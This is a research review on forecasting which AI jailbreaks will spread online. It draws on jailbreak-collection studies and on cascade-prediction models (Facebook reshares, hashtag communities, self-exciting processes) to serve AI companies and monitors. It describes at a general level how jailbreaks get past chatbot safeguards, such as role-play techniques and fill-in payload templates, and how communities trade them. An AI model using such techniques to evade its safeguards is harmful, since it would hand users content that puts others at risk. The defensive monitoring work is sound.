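# Forecasting Which AI Jailbreaks Will Spread Online

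## What a jailbreak forecast has to predict

A jailbreak is a prompt or method that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. Chatbots such as ChatGPT usually have two kinds of safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs screen what users type and what the model answers. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began to trade ways around both. Alex Albert created the website Jailbreak Chat in early 2023. He filled it with prompts from Reddit and other forums, and visitors could add their own and vote on how well each one worked (Fortune, 2023). *Do Anything Now*, a survey of jailbreak prompts shared online by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), reports that the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak gained 12,800 members in six months. The forum had more than 229,000 members when Reddit banned it in December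 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

Safeguards have improved since then, but people still get past them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, among the models that had been jailbroken. New jailbreaks keep appearing, and most vanish, but a few spread across many online communities. A forecast would be useful if it could identify those few from the first hours or days of sharing. Whether such a forecast is right depends on what it says will spread, how far, and by when.

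### Technique, wording and payload

The word "jailbreak" can refer to a technique, a wording or a payload. A technique is the reusable idea, such as asking the model to play a character who follows no rules. The wording is the text of one prompt, and many differently worded prompts can use the same technique. The payload is the harmful request a user inserts into the prompt. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well detectors keep up with new jailbreaks, distinguishes the payload from the "exploit", its term for the text that gets past the safeguards.

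Universal jailbreaks work with a wide range of requests, and the shared version often has a blank space for the user to fill in. Single-purpose jailbreaks are written around one request, typically as a long role-play story, and are of little use for anything else. Piet and colleagues examined 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from the collection that Shen's team had published and found only 938 universal ones. Including or excluding single-purpose prompts therefore gives forecasters very different starting lists, and different estimates of the proportion of jailbreaks that ever spread.

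Techniques are hard to count by machine, so researchers usually count prompt families, which are clusters of similarly worded prompts. Shen and colleagues compared every pair of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts in their data by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, then used a standard algorithm to find densely linked groups, which gave 131 families. They call each family a "jailbreak community", though it is a group of texts, not people.

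*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes jailbreaks as falling into families that each capture one strategy. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested a similar idea on records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard accounts with instructions to a language model and break into other accounts by submitting text that makes the model set those instructions aside. These attacks are closely related to jailbreaks, although they aim for the phrase "access granted" rather than a harmful answer. The study grouped texts into families by the share of five-character strings they had in common, with a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A research assistant who did not know the groupings then compared pairs of texts. Of 130 pairs from within a family, 98% used the same technique, as did 73% of 30 pairs that fell just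 short of the threshold and so landed in different families. Membership in the same family is therefore a safe sign of a shared technique, but one technique can appear in several families, so counts of families will tend to miss part of its spread.

### Windows and horizons

Suppose someone posts a new jailbreak prompt on a forum on a Monday. A reader copies it to a chat server that Wednesday, and a prompt website lists it 23 days after the original post. That delay matches the average that Shen and colleagues measured between a prompt family's first appearance on Reddit or Discord, a chat platform, and its arrival on websites.

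The observation window is the early period that the forecaster may look at, and the horizon is the later time at which someone checks the forecast. In the example, a forecaster with a 24-hour window sees one post on one forum. The same prediction, that the prompt will reach at least three online communities, is wrong at a horizon of 14 days but right at 28 days.

A cascade is the chain of reshares that starts from one post. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) followed cascades of Facebook photos for 28 days after each upload. Its observation window was the first k reshares, whether those took an hour or a week, so that a slow but steady cascade did not count as a failure.

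Almost all cascades stay small, so a forecaster who always answers "no" to the question "will this one become huge?" will nearly always be right without being useful. Cheng and colleagues asked instead whether a cascade with k reshares would grow past the median final size of all cascades that reach k reshares. Half of them do, by definition, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. On Facebook the median was about 2k, because cascade sizes there followed a power law, a distribution with many small values and a few enormous ones, with an exponent α of about 2. Under such a law, the proportion of cascades of size k that go on to reach size s is (k/s)^(α−1). Setting this proportion to one half gives the median, s = 2^(1/(α−1)) × k, which is 2k when α is 2.

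Asking whether a cascade will double is a fair test of whether cascades are predictable at all, but a monitor, meaning anyone who watches for misuse in order to act on it, would ask a different question about jailbreaks. A jailbreak that goes from 5 reshares to 10 has doubled, but few companies would rush out a fix for it. By the same formula, only about one cascade in a hundred grows a hundredfold.

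The example shows a second difference between cascades and jailbreaks. The reader who took the prompt to the chat server on Wednesday and whoever put it on the website both copied and pasted it rather than pressing a share button. The forum's records may therefore show a cascade that never got beyond its first post, even though the prompt is in three places by then.

### Four meanings of "spread"

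"Will it spread?" can mean at least four things, each of which needs different data.

| Target | What would count in the example | Data needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reshares of one post | Forum users pass on Monday's post | The time and source of each reshare | The forum's operator; outsiders often see only a total |
| Arrival in new online communities | The copy on the chat server, the listing on the website | Dated copies from many sites, matched by wording | Anyone who collects public pages; members, for closed channels |
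| More people using the technique | People try the prompt, or a reworded version, with payloads of their own | The prompts that users send to models | AI companies, and whoever runs an open model on their own machines |
| More harm | Someone acts on an answer that the model would otherwise have refused | The model's answers and what people did with them | AI companies for the answers; victims, banks and police for the rest |

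Reshares are the easiest to define but among the hardest for an outsider to observe in full. Cheng and colleagues, two of whom worked at Facebook, had a month of complete records but still needed data on clicks, views and friendships to work out who had actually got a photo from whom.

The number of new online communities a jailbreak reaches is separate from its total number of posts, since ten posts could all be in one forum or spread across ten. *Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events* (2012), which studied how phrases and ideas travel between blogs, therefore counted both the posts that mentioned an item by a given time and the clusters of linked blogs with at least one such post. For jailbreaks, outside researchers can observe spread to new communities better than the other forecast targets, but their coverage is still limited. Shen's team, for example, found its Discord servers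 through a public directory, checked the 20 largest that matched the keyword "ChatGPT", and ended up with six.

People who read a jailbreak may never try it. Of the attack texts that players received in the game Tensor Trust, they used only 1.45% against someone else within a week. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), on AI tools among cybercriminals, likewise warns that adoption of a new technology is neither simple nor inevitable. Tensor Trust logged every attack, but such records are rare. Piet and colleagues note that privacy restrictions keep researchers from seeing real user traffic on commercial chatbots, so they simulated users with votes from Jailbreak Chat. Half of the simulated users picked jailbreaks in proportion to total votes, as a novice might, and the other half in proportion to how fast the votes were rising. This is a reasonable way to build test data for a detector,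 but it assumes that popularity predicts use, which a forecaster would need to establish.

Harm is the hardest outcome to infer from sharing data. Laboratory tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a jailbreak obtains the forbidden answer. Some of those requests might have succeeded without the jailbreak. In the 2023 tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak and 68.5% with one, on average. The questions it answered most often without one were on subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice. Some real misuse hardly requires a jailbreak either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who had ChatGPT write engaging messages to their targets. A jailbreak can also cause severe harm without spreading widely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the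 terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. A technique taught only within a group would not show up as popular on any forum.

### Who would want the forecast

AI companies have the most direct use for early notice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and they could use a forecast to decide which one to fix first. Platforms could review or remove a post before people copy it elsewhere, a milder step than closing a whole forum as Reddit did. Researchers could start recording a jailbreak while it is still obscure and test which other models it works on. Public bodies such as the AI Security Institute could add the jailbreak to their tests and alert companies that have not yet seen it.

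Everyone using the forecast would be acting on a probability, and a false alarm would have different consequences for each of them. An AI company that already has the prompt may prefer to test it, because a test shows directly whether the jailbreak works on its model. The forecast is useful only when there are more reports than people can handle, or when a fix has drawbacks, such as more refusals of harmless requests.

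### Two separate lines of research

Cascade prediction and jailbreak measurement have developed separately. Researchers in cascade prediction forecast the spread of photos, links, hashtags and news phrases, often with full records from a platform, and check their forecasts against what happened. Researchers who measure jailbreaks collect prompts, group them and test them on models. They still rely on data from 2023 to describe who shares what. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (October 2026), for example, cites the 131 prompt families identified by Shen's team. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have forecast the spread of jailbreaks from early sharing and then checked the result.

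The nearest attempt is *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for monitoring jailbreaks and similar attacks across Discord, Reddit, GitHub and other sites. The design includes a risk score with six components, one of which is "propagation velocity", the speed at which a prompt moves between online communities. The plan was to retest each prompt after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. The study itself covered a snapshot of 198 prompts from January to May 2025, used an initial score with three components (potential harm, sophistication and community adoption), and left the retests for later. *PrompTrend* reports an AUC of 0.72, which is the chance that the score ranks a random prompt that worked against a model above a random one that didn't, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. This AUC doesn't measure whether the score can pick out prompts that will spread.

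Chen and colleagues also came close, with a full record of who received each attack and who reused it, but they measured reuse after the fact and made no forecasts. The Jailbreak Chat votes might support a small test. Piet's team recovered them from 188 archived copies of the site, covering 76 jailbreaks between February and December 2023. For their own purpose, they dated each jailbreak from the day its votes peaked and discarded the earlier data, which a forecaster would need. The archived copies contain some of this earlier data, but 76 jailbreaks are few, and votes on one website are closer to a measure of approval than to a measure of any of the four kinds of spread.

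## Platform studies of the early signs of wide sharing

Research on the early signs of wide sharing usually starts from the Facebook study by Cheng and colleagues. They sampled public photos uploaded in June 2013 and kept the 150,572 that had at least five reshares. These photos had 9,233,300 reshares, an average of 61 each, but the median was ten. The researchers used each photo's first five reshares to predict whether its total would reach ten. They used logistic regression, a standard method that weights each measured feature and turns the weighted sum into a probability.

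Predictions using all the features were right for 79.5% of photos, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then repeated the test with one class of features at a time.

| Features used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.5% | 0.877 |
| Timing only | 78.0% | 0.870 |
| Resharers only | 73.0% | 0.797 |
| All except timing | 72.2% | 0.794 |
| Structure (shape of the reshare tree) only | 67.1% | 0.735 |
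| Original poster only | 63.7% | 0.707 |
| Content only | 55.8% | 0.582 |

Timing features alone predicted almost as well as all the features combined. Removing them lowered accuracy by only seven points, so the other features must carry much of the same information. This overlap is useful for a monitor who knows who shared a jailbreak but not exactly when.

### The five classes of features

Timing features measure how fast people are sharing. Cheng and colleagues used the time from the upload to each reshare, the average gap between reshares in the first and second halves of the window, whether the gaps were shrinking, and how many people saw the photo per unit of time. The pace in the second half was the best single measurement, with an accuracy of 73%. Rapid sharing may mean that people like a photo or that the site is showing it to many of them, and either way more people can pass it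 on. For jailbreaks, a monitor could measure the hours between the first and fifth copies of a prompt and check whether the gaps are getting shorter. Reddit offers more detailed data. In *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025) used the site's official data interface to track memes' votes, comments and crossposts, at first every five minutes. Votes need careful interpretation, however, because a site may use them to decide what people see. Jailbreak Chat listed prompts by upvotes minus downvotes, as Piet and colleagues describe, so prompts that were already popular were also the easiest to find.

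Structural features describe the reshare tree, which links each reshare to the post it came from. The Facebook researchers measured the tree's depth, counted the friendships among early resharers, and noted whether anyone without a direct connection to the original poster had reshared the photo. Such a reshare could mean that the photo appeals to people outside the poster's circle, and this yes-or-no feature alone gave an accuracy of 65%. Broad trees, in which the early reshares come straight from the original post, doubled more often than deep ones, in which each reshare leads to the next. A broad start probably reflects a large following for pages, which are the Facebook accounts of companies, brands and celebrities. The researchers speculate that for ordinary users it reflects a photo's appeal to less well-connected people, who reshare more readily.

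Outsiders can rarely see these trees. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, point out that services such as X and Bluesky credit every reshare to the original poster, which makes every tree look flat. They rebuilt plausible trees for Twitter from follower counts and timing, then ranked accounts by the reshares each had prompted. The new ranking had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.33 with the ranking from the platform's own data, where 1 would mean no change. Nobody has the true trees to check either ranking against. Jailbreaks are even harder to trace, because people copy and paste them. A monitor could instead record whether a prompt has appeared outside the forum where it started, and in how many online communities. Not having the tree may not matter much, because Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting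 the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, found that adding measures of depth and timing to a count of shares in the first 30 minutes raised the explained variation in later growth only from 31% to 32%, although the gain was larger for cascades that were already active.

The original poster's features included whether the account was a person or a page, its number of friends or followers, how long it had existed and how often its owner used Facebook. A poster with many followers starts with a larger audience, but this advantage had faded by the time a photo had 100 reshares. On a forum, a monitor could check the account's age, how many members might see the post, and whether the same person's earlier jailbreaks spread. Reddit also publishes each user's karma, a running total of the votes on their posts and comments. An account created for a single post would have little useful history.

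Cheng's team also measured the resharers' average numbers of friends and followers, how many of them were pages, how active they were, and how many people had seen their reshares. These features predicted growth better than those of the original poster, perhaps because they show whose audiences the photo has reached since the upload. Photos with more reshares per view also tended to spread further. A monitor will seldom have view counts but can often see who is reposting a jailbreak. Someone who runs a prompt website or is active in several online communities can bring it to new readers, while another regular on the same forum mostly reaches people who may have already seen it.

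Content features were the weakest predictors. The researchers used image-recognition software to estimate, for example, whether a photo showed food, a landmark or overlaid text, and counted the positive and negative words in captions. The word counts did no better than chance, and even copies of the same photo ended up with very different numbers of reshares. Better software has not made content much more predictive. Dogan and colleagues had Google's Gemini label the images, text and context of Reddit memes. Two hours after posting, a model using those labels had an AUC of 0.67, against 0.87 for one using timing. Unlike photos, jailbreaks can work or fail, and a monitor can measure this by testing a prompt on current models. Whether prompts with a higher attack success rate spread further is an open question.

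### The same test on other sites

Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, repeated the test on four other sites: Last.fm (music), Flickr (photos), Goodreads (books) and Twitter. They counted adoptions, such as favouriting a photo or tweeting a link, instead of reshares. Their predictions were 73% to 83% accurate with all features, and more than 70% accurate on every site with only the time an item took to reach five adoptions.

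A model trained on timing from one site also worked on the others, losing at most five percentage points, even though the median item took one day to reach five adoptions on Flickr and 15 days on Goodreads. Structural features transferred badly. Close ties among early adopters went with higher popularity on Flickr but lower popularity on Last.fm. A monitor has few past jailbreak cascades to learn from, so timing is the safest of these signals to learn from other kinds of sharing.

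However, speed explains little about why an item spreads. When Shulman and colleagues compared only items that had gained five adoptions within the same period, accuracy fell below 65% on all three sites where they could run the test. These methods would therefore only help a monitor to a limited extent in choosing between two prompts spreading equally fast.

### From doubling to a hundredfold increase

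In the Facebook test, the median of ten reshares is double the starting five, as the power law for cascade sizes implies. Among cascades with at least k reshares, a power law with exponent α gives a final size x the probability density

p(x) = ((α − 1) / k) × (x / k)^(−α).

Integrating this density from m × k to infinity gives the proportion of cascades that grow to at least m times k:

P(size ≥ m × k) = m^(−(α − 1)).

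With α = 2, the proportion is 1/m, so half of the cascades double, and a cascade with 5 reshares has a 1% chance of reaching 500.

Later Facebook data fit this rule well. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) analysed about one billion posts from the months around the 2020 US election, each reshared at least once. By the rule, 1% of them should have reached 100 reshares, and 1.2% did. The rule fits less well when users and pages are separated. In the 2013 photo data, 5% of cascades with 5 reshares should have reached 100, but 11% of those from pages did and only 2% of those from ordinary users. Cheng and colleagues estimated an exponent of 2.2 for users' cascades of ten or more reshares. If that exponent held from five reshares upwards, a user's photo with 5 reshares would have only a 0.4% chance of reaching 500.

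Predicting which cascades will grow from 5 reshares to 500 is much harder than predicting which will double. Suppose that a forecaster is wrong about one in five of the cascades that reach the target and one in five of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 cascades were going to double, the forecaster would flag 500, and 400 of those flags would be correct. If only ten of the 1,000 were going to reach 500 reshares, the same error rate would produce eight correct flags and 198 false alarms.

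A forecaster may still be able to rank the rare successes well. Cheng's team found that accuracy rose to 92.6% when they compared only the top and bottom quarters of photos. In *From Veracity to Diffusion*, Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero (2025) used the likes on the first ten tweets about a news story to predict whether its total likes would pass the median or reach the top 5%. For real stories, the AUC was 0.73 for the median target (about 20 likes) and 0.91 for the top 5% (more than 59,000). For fake stories, it fell from 0.67 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. The totals included the likes on the first ten tweets, which makes the task easier than forecasting future likes alone. Because the results are mixed, a monitor cannot assume that a score on the doubling task will carry over to very large cascades.

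### Longer windows and ordinary users

Forecasts improved as Cheng and colleagues observed more of each cascade. They could predict more accurately whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with 5 would reach 10, even though the first photo needed 25 more reshares and the second only 5.

They also used a fixed set of photos, those that reached at least 100 reshares, and predicted which would end up above the median for that group. Accuracy rose linearly as they used more of the first 100 reshares. They found no early "sweet spot" where a forecaster would already have most of the benefit of waiting. A monitor therefore has no natural moment to issue a forecast, since each further copy of a jailbreak improves the forecast but leaves less time to act on it.

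Accuracy was also higher for photo cascades started by pages (above 80%) than for those started by ordinary users (just under 70%). Since pages started 81% of the cascades, the overall figure of 79.5% mainly reflects them. The researchers suggest that page cascades are more predictable because much of their spread comes from a few accounts with large followings. A person posting a jailbreak on a forum is usually more like an ordinary user, so the lower figure is the better guide for those posts. A popular prompt website is more like a page because it can show a jailbreak to many visitors at once.

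Moderation may push unwanted material towards the less predictable kind of cascade. In the 2020 data, pages started slightly more than half of all cascades with at least 100 reshares, but ordinary users started 89% of those that fact-checkers had rated false. González-Bailón and colleagues think this is probably because Facebook penalized pages and groups, but not individual users, for repeatedly posting falsehoods. The false posts also spread more slowly, through long chains of people. If moderation affects jailbreaks in the same way, a forecaster who relies on speed will underestimate some that eventually spread widely.

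### What the Facebook photos leave out

The photo data omit two kinds of post that matter for jailbreaks. Cheng and colleagues excluded any photo that disappeared within the 28 days. Moderators may delete a jailbreak post because it is spreading, so a forecaster who drops deleted posts could lose some of the most important cases. The researchers also excluded posts that were not public, but jailbreaks often first appear in chat servers. Gasmi and colleagues report that 42.9% of the jailbreaks in the *PrompTrend* data were first seen on Discord.

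The study's minimum of five reshares also limits how far its results apply. By the 1/m rule, only one in five posts with a single reshare reaches five, so by the time a monitor sees the fifth copy of a jailbreak, most of the jailbreaks that fail to spread have already dropped out. Forecasts made after the first or second copy cannot rely on the 79.5% or any other accuracy figure from this study.

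### Spread across network communities

Speed ignores where the early sharers are. Whether this matters depends on how people come to adopt the thing they are sharing.

A simple contagion, like many diseases, can spread through a single contact, while people adopt a complex contagion only after several of their contacts have. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a research review, describes costly, difficult or unfamiliar behaviours as likely to need this reinforcement. A complex contagion may therefore spread within a tightly knit group, where members hear about the same thing from several friends, but never leave it because too few links lead out of the group to provide the same reinforcement.

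Weng, Menczer and Ahn (2013), in *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks*, tested whether this difference could help predict which Twitter hashtags would become popular. They collected a 10% sample of public tweets in English over about a month in spring 2012, which gave them nearly 122 million tweets with hashtags. They also mapped mutual follows among 595,460 randomly chosen users. An algorithm divided this network into communities, meaning clusters of accounts with many links among themselves. These communities need not match any forum or server that the users would recognise.

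For each new hashtag, the researchers used the first 50 tweets in their sample to measure how concentrated it was among communities. They calculated the share of tweets that came from the hashtag's main community and the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each community's share of the tweets. Entropy is zero when all the tweets come from one community and rises as they spread more evenly over many. If a monitor found ten copies of a jailbreak, seven on one forum and one on each of three others, the main forum's share would be 0.7 and the entropy about 1.36 bits.

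The researchers compared the real hashtags with three simulations. In the first, a hashtag passed from neighbour to neighbour like a disease. In the second, the next person to adopt a hashtag was always the one with the most neighbours already using it. In the third, hashtags could pass only between members of the same community. Most real hashtags stayed small and were about as concentrated as those in the second and third simulations, or more so. The few that became popular resembled the first simulation from early on. They had crossed into many communities, and people had needed fewer exposures before using them.

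This difference helped with forecasting. The researchers trained a model to identify the top tenth of hashtags by number of users, using the early community measures and two basic ones, the number of early adopters and the number of neighbours they could still reach. The model had a precision of 62% and a sensitivity of 42%. With only the two basic measures, precision was 17% and sensitivity was 13%. Random picks achieved 9% on both.

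These are strong results for a fairly rare outcome, but the predictions were not very early. Fifty tweets in a 10% sample correspond to roughly 500 on Twitter as a whole, far more copies than a monitor would want to wait for. The basic model was also a weak comparison, because it had no measure of speed. *Predicting Successful Memes using Network and Community Structure* (Weng, Menczer and Ahn, 2014) addressed this weakness by including the timing of adoptions. Community features were still the strongest predictors, and early popularity was a poor one. *Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events* had already found that the early movement of phrases through networks of blogs predicted their success much better than simple features of their language did.

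On Facebook, by contrast, speed was the best predictor. One explanation, from *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter*, is that a retweet cascade passes from person to person, so its early speed shows how interesting people find the tweet. Hashtags depend more on broadcasting to large audiences, so their early speed is less informative. The two teams also predicted different outcomes, since Cheng's team predicted growth past the median and Weng's team predicted membership in the top tenth.

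A jailbreak prompt that people paste into one forum after another spreads more like a hashtag than a reshared photo. Its copies don't form a single tree of reshares, and several people may introduce it to different places independently. Forecasts should therefore give the number of online communities it has reached at least as much weight as its speed.

### Which kind of contagion a jailbreak resembles

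Passing on a jailbreak seems close to a simple contagion, because copying a prompt takes seconds and a person who has seen it once can post it elsewhere. People may hesitate more to use one, since the prompt may look strange, newcomers may doubt that it works, and some will worry about losing their account. Comments and votes from people who have tried it could provide the reinforcement that a complex contagion needs. But anyone can test a prompt in a minute, so other people's opinions should matter less than they do for, say, joining a protest. Learning a technique well enough to write new prompts takes more effort, and is the most likely of these behaviours to depend on encouragement and help from others.

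A jailbreak could therefore reach many online communities as a simple contagion while its use grows as a complex one. Nobody appears to have tested this. Weng's team was able to count how many times people had encountered a hashtag before using it. A similar test for jailbreaks would need records of which posts people saw before first trying a prompt.

Concentration in one place can also have a cause that neither model includes. Shen and colleagues found that a prompt family they call "Anarchy" took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Members had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Its early concentration would have made "Anarchy" look like a hashtag that interests only one group, when people were holding it back because they valued it.

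## Growth models, experiments and the part played by chance

The platform studies found that content that spreads quickly at first usually reaches a large final size. One explanation, used in self-exciting models (which statisticians call Hawkes processes), is that each share brings in new readers, some of whom share in turn. Researchers have applied such models to retweets on Twitter and discussions on Reddit, according to *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards* (2025). A monitor could use one to forecast a jailbreak's final share count from the times of its early shares, and to estimate how much of the outcome is due to chance.

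### How each share raises the rate of later ones

The model describes the rate at which new shares arrive:

λ(t) = μ + Σ n × h(t − tᵢ), summed over every share i made before time t.

- λ(t) is the expected number of new shares per hour at time t.
- μ is the background rate, for shares that no earlier share caused, such as those by people who find the jailbreak through a search engine.
- tᵢ is the time of share i.
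- n is the branching factor, the average number of further shares that one share directly causes.
- h(u) is the memory kernel, which spreads those n shares over the time u since the share that caused them. The area under it is 1.

In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) uses the kernel h(u) = βe^(−βu), where 1/β is the average delay between a share and those it causes. If the average delay is two hours and n is 0.8, each share adds 0.4 shares per hour to the rate at first, but only about 0.15 after two hours. In total, it causes 0.8 further shares on average. When several shares arrive close together, their effects add up and the rate jumps. During a quiet spell, the rate falls back towards μ. Fifty shares in the past hour are therefore a much better sign of growth than fifty shares last month.

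Whether growth dies out depends on the branching factor, n. On average, one share causes n others, which cause n² more, then n³, and so on. If n is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the one before, and the average total, including the first share, is 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n). If n is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The count is still finite at any moment, as Sornette points out, but it grows exponentially when n is above 1. In practice, this growth ends when people lose interest or nearly everyone who might share the item has seen it.

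Basic branching models leave out reinforcement from several contacts at once, as Motter and Yang note in *The Unfolding and Control of Network Cascades* (2017). These models are therefore a better fit for people passing on a prompt than for people learning the technique behind it.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that a monitor has counted 50 shares of a jailbreak and expects ten more direct reshares from people who have seen those 50 but have not yet reacted. The ten will cause 10n more, which will cause 10n² more, and so on. If no new shares come from outside, the expected further growth is

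10 + 10n + 10n² + … = 10/(1 − n).

| Branching factor n | Expected further shares | Expected final size | Change in forecast if n is off by 0.01 | Standard deviation from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 100 | about 2.5 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 150 | about 10 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 250 | about 40 | 283 |

When n is close to 1, a small error in n causes a large error in the forecast, because the formula divides by 1 − n, which is then close to zero. If the true value is 0.9 and the monitor estimates 0.95, the forecast is 250 instead of 150. An estimate of 0.85 gives 117, so overestimates distort the forecast more than underestimates of the same size.

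The last column applies even when the monitor knows n exactly. It assumes that the number of shares each share causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The standard deviation of the final size is then √(10/(1 − n)³). At n = 0.95 this is larger than the expected final size, so a forecast of 250 could be far from the result even if it were the best possible. *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards* lists the Poisson assumption among the weaknesses of existing models. If a few posts cause most of the further shares, as superspreaders do in an epidemic, chance has an even larger effect than the table shows.

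### SEISMIC

Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, used a model of this kind to forecast how many retweets a tweet would get. They replaced the fixed branching factor with two things that they could measure or estimate separately:

λ(t) = p(t) × Σ dᵢ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the number of followers of sharer i, counting the original poster as the first sharer. The memory kernel φ describes how long people take to react, and p(t) is the tweet's "infectiousness", the probability that someone who sees it at time t will retweet it. The branching factor n is p times the average number of followers. To forecast the final count, the researchers multiply p by the number of followers who have yet to react, which gives the expected direct retweets (the "ten" in the example). They then divide by 1 − n and add the retweets so far.

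Infectiousness usually falls as news gets old, so Zhao and colleagues estimated it mainly from the latest retweets. They also multiplied the forecast of further growth by factors chosen to fit earlier tweets: 0.80 after ten minutes, 0.56 after an hour and 0.33 after six hours.

They tested the method on a complete record of Twitter from October and November 2011, using only tweets that reached at least 50 retweets. They took the count after 14 days as final. Ten minutes after posting, the median error was 25% of the final count, and after an hour it was 15%. These percentages understate the error in forecasting future growth, because the final count includes retweets that have already happened. If a tweet has received 50 of its eventual 150 retweets, a 15% error in the total is 22.5 retweets, or 22.5% of the 100 still to come.

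SEISMIC was also good at finding the biggest tweets. The 500 tweets with the highest forecasts ten minutes after posting included 78 of the 100 that ended up with the most retweets. After six hours, the top 500 included 93 of them. A monitor with enough staff to check 500 tweets would have caught most of the top 100, but more than 400 of the tweets it checked would have been outside that group.

When the estimated branching factor is 1 or more, the method gives no finite forecast. This happened with 1.8% of tweets after 15 minutes and 0.67% after six hours. One of them, about the death of the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi, stayed above the threshold for 70 minutes and became the fifth most retweeted tweet in the test. A monitor would have had no forecast for it during that time, but could have treated the missing forecast as a warning.

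*Marked Self-Exciting Point Process Modelling of Information Diffusion on Twitter* (2018) reports better forecasts than SEISMIC's with a related model. Either model would be harder to use on jailbreaks. SEISMIC needs the time of each share, the size of each sharer's audience and a reaction-time curve for the whole network. A prompt that people copy from Discord to Reddit and then to a website has no single reaction-time curve, and the websites in the data from Shen's team lagged by weeks. Perhaps few jailbreaks reach 50 recorded shares, and a monitor would want a forecast well before then.

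### Why the branching factor is hard to estimate

Fifty shares would be too few to estimate n precisely, even if a monitor could see who had copied a jailbreak from whom. Under the Poisson assumption, an estimate based on m shares has a standard error of about √(n/m), provided that there has been time for others to copy those shares. With n = 0.9 and 50 shares, the standard error is 0.13. All three values in the table are within one standard error of 0.9, and so is 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 9,000 shares.

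Averaging the number of reshares per post over the whole life of a cascade does not help. A finished cascade of 100 reshares contains 101 posts, including the original, so the average is 0.99 however the cascade grew. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that if infectiousness is assumed to be constant, its estimate comes out nearly the same for every large cascade. This is another reason they gave more weight to recent retweets.

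Recent growth is also a noisy guide. Sornette simulated a process with a true n of 1.10, estimated n from the growth rate in three short windows of one run, and got 1.41, 1.21 and 1.32. With a true n of 1.40, the estimates were much closer, at 1.37, 1.38 and 1.40, because strong growth stands out more from the noise.

Turning a growth rate into a branching factor, n, also requires knowing how quickly people react. With Sornette's kernel, the growth rate is β(n − 1), where 1/β is the average delay before a person reacts. If sharing grows at a rate of 0.1 per day, n is 1.1 when the average delay is one day but 1.3 when it is three days. Nobody appears to have published these delays for individual shares of jailbreaks.

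The branching factor can also change during the spread. In another simulation, Sornette set n to 0.65, raised it to 1.35 for eight average delays, then returned it to 0.65. A model that assumed a constant n gave a median estimate of 0.96. A monitor using this estimate after the burst would multiply the expected direct reshares by 25, when the correct multiplier was about three. A patch that makes a jailbreak stop working could cause the same mistake.

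Outside attention causes a different error. If a news article sends readers to a jailbreak, many of the new shares were not prompted by earlier ones. A model with a constant background rate will attribute some of them to earlier shares and overstate n. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) describes this problem in models of financial trading. Sornette's remedy is to fit one model in which the background rate rises and another in which n rises, then keep the one that explains the data better. In simulations where only the background rate had risen, this method wrongly detected a burst of sharing less than 1% of the time. A monitor could also check whether a popular site had linked to the prompt.

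### The same songs in separate worlds

Nobody can tell from a single cascade how much of its size was luck, because nobody can see how else it might have gone. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running the same process several times from the same starting point. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Visitors who listened to a song had to rate it and could then download it.

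The researchers ran two experiments of about 7,000 people each. In both, they randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, who also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The first experiment showed the songs in random order. The second ranked them by downloads, which made popularity much more noticeable.

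The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Its share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Quality still mattered. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues concluded that when people can see each other's choices, no amount of skill or information can make success fully predictable.

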